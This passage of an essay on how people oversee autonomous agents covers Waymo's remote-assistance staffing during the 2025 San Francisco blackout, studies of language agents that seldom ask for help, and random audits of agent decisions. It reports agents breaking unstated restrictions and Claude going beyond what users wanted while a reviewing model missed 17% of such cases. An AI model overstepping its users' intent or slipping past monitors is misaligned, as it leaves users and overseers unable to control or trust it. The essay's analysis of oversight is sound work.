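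Seventy is nearly three times the 25 in the example, but these figures don't include how often the cars ask or how long an answer takes. Waymo gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each worker on duty, so the workers could spend at most about 1.8 minutes per ride on average.

The fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 by October, and Waymo reportedly aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would require about 470 workers on duty. For 70 workers to manage, each car would have to ask for help about a seventh as often. Outsiders have trouble judging how safe that would be. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated seven companies and found a "stunning lack of transparency" about their remote assistance.

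### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

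The cars coped at first. A Waymo director told city officials that the trouble came as the blackout continued into the evening (The Voice of San Francisco). The officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times, and one emergency worker spent 53 minutes on hold (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*).

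This confirms the staffing example's point that one event can overwhelm a team that is large enough on an ordinary day. The one-minute answers look too optimistic, though, because seventy people could answer 1,600 one-minute requests in 23 minutes, and the stops were spread over hours. Probably the cars made many more requests than there were long stops, the answers took much longer, or fewer people were available to help.

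The example also treats each request as separate. A commentary from Stanford CIS points out that some stalled cars were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also hit cellular networks. A car without a connection can't reach a helper, no matter how many are on duty.

A company should therefore plan what an agent does while it waits. A refund agent can usually leave a ticket open for two hours, but a self-driving car can't stay in an intersection. When many copies ask the same question, the company could also have one person answer for all of them. That would clear the queue in a minute, but a wrong answer would reach every copy.

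### Language agents that ask too little

Language agents often fail to ask for help when they should. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each did 100 office tasks whose instructions lacked something important. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude asked, they were on average 43% and 50% of the way through their work, and may already have acted on a wrong guess.

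An agent that questions everything is no use to a busy team, so *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on a mix of tasks, only half of which have missing details. In a shopping task, for example, the instructions may omit the color, which the agent can learn by asking.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined which gaps in the instructions lead agents to ask for help. The researchers took 48 computer tasks, made parts of the instructions vague or removed them, and ran five models with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and input. When the instructions omitted a restriction, such as a ban on opening certain files, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but kept to the restriction in only 4.7% of runs. With full instructions, they kept to the restrictions in 98.7% of runs.

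The researchers didn't answer the agents' questions, but they used the runs with full instructions to estimate the effect of complete answers. When the goal was missing, answers would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%. When a restriction was missing, they would have raised compliance only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because the agents seldom asked. An agent can notice that it has no goal, but it may have no reason to suspect that an unmentioned rule exists. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks with one harness and in about 9–11% with the other three.

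Companies can require an agent to get approval instead of letting it decide whether to ask. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, by default asks before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests and that many stop paying close attention. Anthropic now offers a mode in which another model reviews risky actions and involves a person only after repeated refusals.

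The reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A more cautious first stage missed only 6.6%, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions, and it advises against replacing careful human review with this mode when the stakes are high.

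### Random checks for confident mistakes

The most serious objection to relying on requests is that a confidently wrong agent doesn't ask for help. Cohen's learner has the same weakness if the true demonstrator isn't among its models, because all the models it keeps may agree on the wrong action. If a mistake produces no sign of uncertainty, neither a lower threshold for asking nor more helpers will prompt a request.

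The best reply is to have people check a random sample of the decisions that agents make without asking. If each of the 3,000 refund agents handles ten tickets an hour, together they ask people about 1,500 tickets and decide the other 28,500 alone. At one minute per check, reviewing 1% of those 28,500 takes 285 minutes of work an hour, which requires about five more people.

| Share of unasked decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions per day | Expected number found per day |
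|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 684 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 0.07, or about one every two weeks |

Checking a random 1% of actions lets 99% of the mistakes through, so these checks are mainly useful for revealing a fault that the company can then correct in every copy. They take too long to catch rare faults that do great harm, so the store could require approval for every large payment that it can't reverse and check 1% of everything else.

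Reviewers can also be wrong, or approve things out of habit as Claude Code's users do. The store can measure this by mixing in tickets with known mistakes. If the reviewers catch 15 out of 20, they probably miss about a quarter of similar real mistakes. But if they all misunderstand the refund policy the same way the agent does, they will approve its mistakes however many tickets they check, unless someone who knows the policy prepares the test tickets.
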